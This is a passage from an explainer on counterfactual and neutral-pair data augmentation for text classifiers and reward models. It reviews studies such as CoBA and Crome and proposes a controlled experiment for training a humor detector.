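Half-successful edits are harder to notice than complete failures. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* gives the example of changing "The trackpad is nice and smooth" to "The trackpad is poor and smooth", which both praises and criticizes the same part. Its system therefore repairs each edit, then separately checks, among other things, whether the intended opinion changed and whether the sentence contradicts itself. A humor editor could likewise check for a second joke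 elsewhere in the text.

More recently, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) have argued in *CoBA* that minimal edits limit the variety of the training data. They use a language model to break a text into short statements, each with a subject, predicate and object. The model then changes the statements that determine the label, keeps those with suspected spurious words, and writes a new text from the result.

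BERT trained with these looser rewrites scored 87.2% on Kaushik and colleagues' revised film reviews, slightly above the 86.1% it reached with edits from an earlier automatic method. The reported gain over training without edits is much larger, but it is hard to trust because Jin and colleagues' unaugmented BERT scored only 52.3% on the revised reviews, while Kaushik and colleagues' unaugmented versions scored 82% to 88%. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that looser edits are better for training. Small edits are still better for testing, because they make failures easier to interpret.

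Bad enough edits can lower accuracy even when they are added to the ordinary training data. *Macro* (2026) tested edits from three methods as additional training data for classifiers in several languages. Only the paper's own method improved accuracy on both datasets, and one of the others lowered it on both, by 0.8% and 2.2%. These were ordinary test sets, so the results don't show how the edits affect accuracy on new data.

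### Pairs that should get the same score

A detector trained only on edits that change the label may become too sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines label-changing edits with neutral pairs to train reward models. These models score a chatbot's answers and learn from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. They can learn to favor long or neatly formatted answers because people often happened to prefer them.

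In the Crome method, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also creates neutral pairs by putting two answers under an unrelated question. Because neither answer is relevant, the reward model learns to treat them as a tie, however much they differ in length or style.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss for a neutral pair is

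−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is smallest at Δ = 0, where it is about 0.69, and rises to about 1.13 when the scores differ by 2. For a pair with a preferred answer, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead grows.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, a model based on Gemma-2-9B averaged 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method, and 87.8% with Crome. With a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, Crome beat the earlier method by only 1.1 points and did worse than it on difficult chat questions. But every version of Crome with neutral pairs was more robust than one trained with label-changing edits alone. Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrases as neutral pairs, but warn that rewriting an answer can accidentally change its quality.

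For humor, the simplest neutral pair would be a joke and a rewording that keeps it funny, both labelled "humorous". If the same language model writes both the rewordings and the unfunned versions, its style also becomes a less useful cue. The warning about paraphrases applies even more strongly to jokes. Nobody seems to have tried this for a humor detector.

### Choosing the amount and variety of edits

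These results suggest adding a modest number of varied edits to the ordinary training data and checking whether they help more than an equal number of new ordinary texts. The procedure below is untested for humor, but each step addresses a problem from the experiments above.

1. Set aside three tests before writing any training edits: ordinary texts from the original source, edited pairs by a different editor, and jokes and serious texts from another source. Record accuracy on jokes and on serious texts separately.
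2. Sort a sample of the jokes by what makes them funny, such as an absurd word, a pun, or an impossible combination of ordinary things. Write edits for every group, and don't always change the same part of the text.
3. Have people check that each edit removed the humor and makes sense.
4. Start with edits as about a tenth of the training data. This is close to the shares that did little or no harm in the experiments with film reviews and sentence pairs.
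5. Train the detector on several versions of the data, each with several random seeds. With 2,000 ordinary texts and a budget for 200 more, the versions could be:

| Version | Added to the 2,000 ordinary texts |
|---|---|
| A | 200 new ordinary serious texts |
| B | 200 edits of the most common type |
| C | 200 edits of several types |
| D | 100 edits of several types and 100 rewordings of jokes that are still funny |

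All four versions are the same size, so comparing A with C measures the value of editing, and comparing B with C measures the value of variety. Version D tests whether rewordings help. It contains more humorous texts than the others, but the developer can correct for this by weighting the loss.

If C does no better than A on texts from another source, ordinary texts are better value, unless edits are much cheaper or the detector will often be used on serious texts that closely resemble jokes. If C does better, the developer can double the number of edits, again with a control of the same size. The developer can stop when the score on the other source levels off or the detector starts to miss more jokes.

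The developer should also train a version of C without one type of edit and test it on that type. If this version does worse than A on the test, training on the remaining edits has made the detector ignore something that matters, and writing new types of edit will probably help more than writing more of the existing types.
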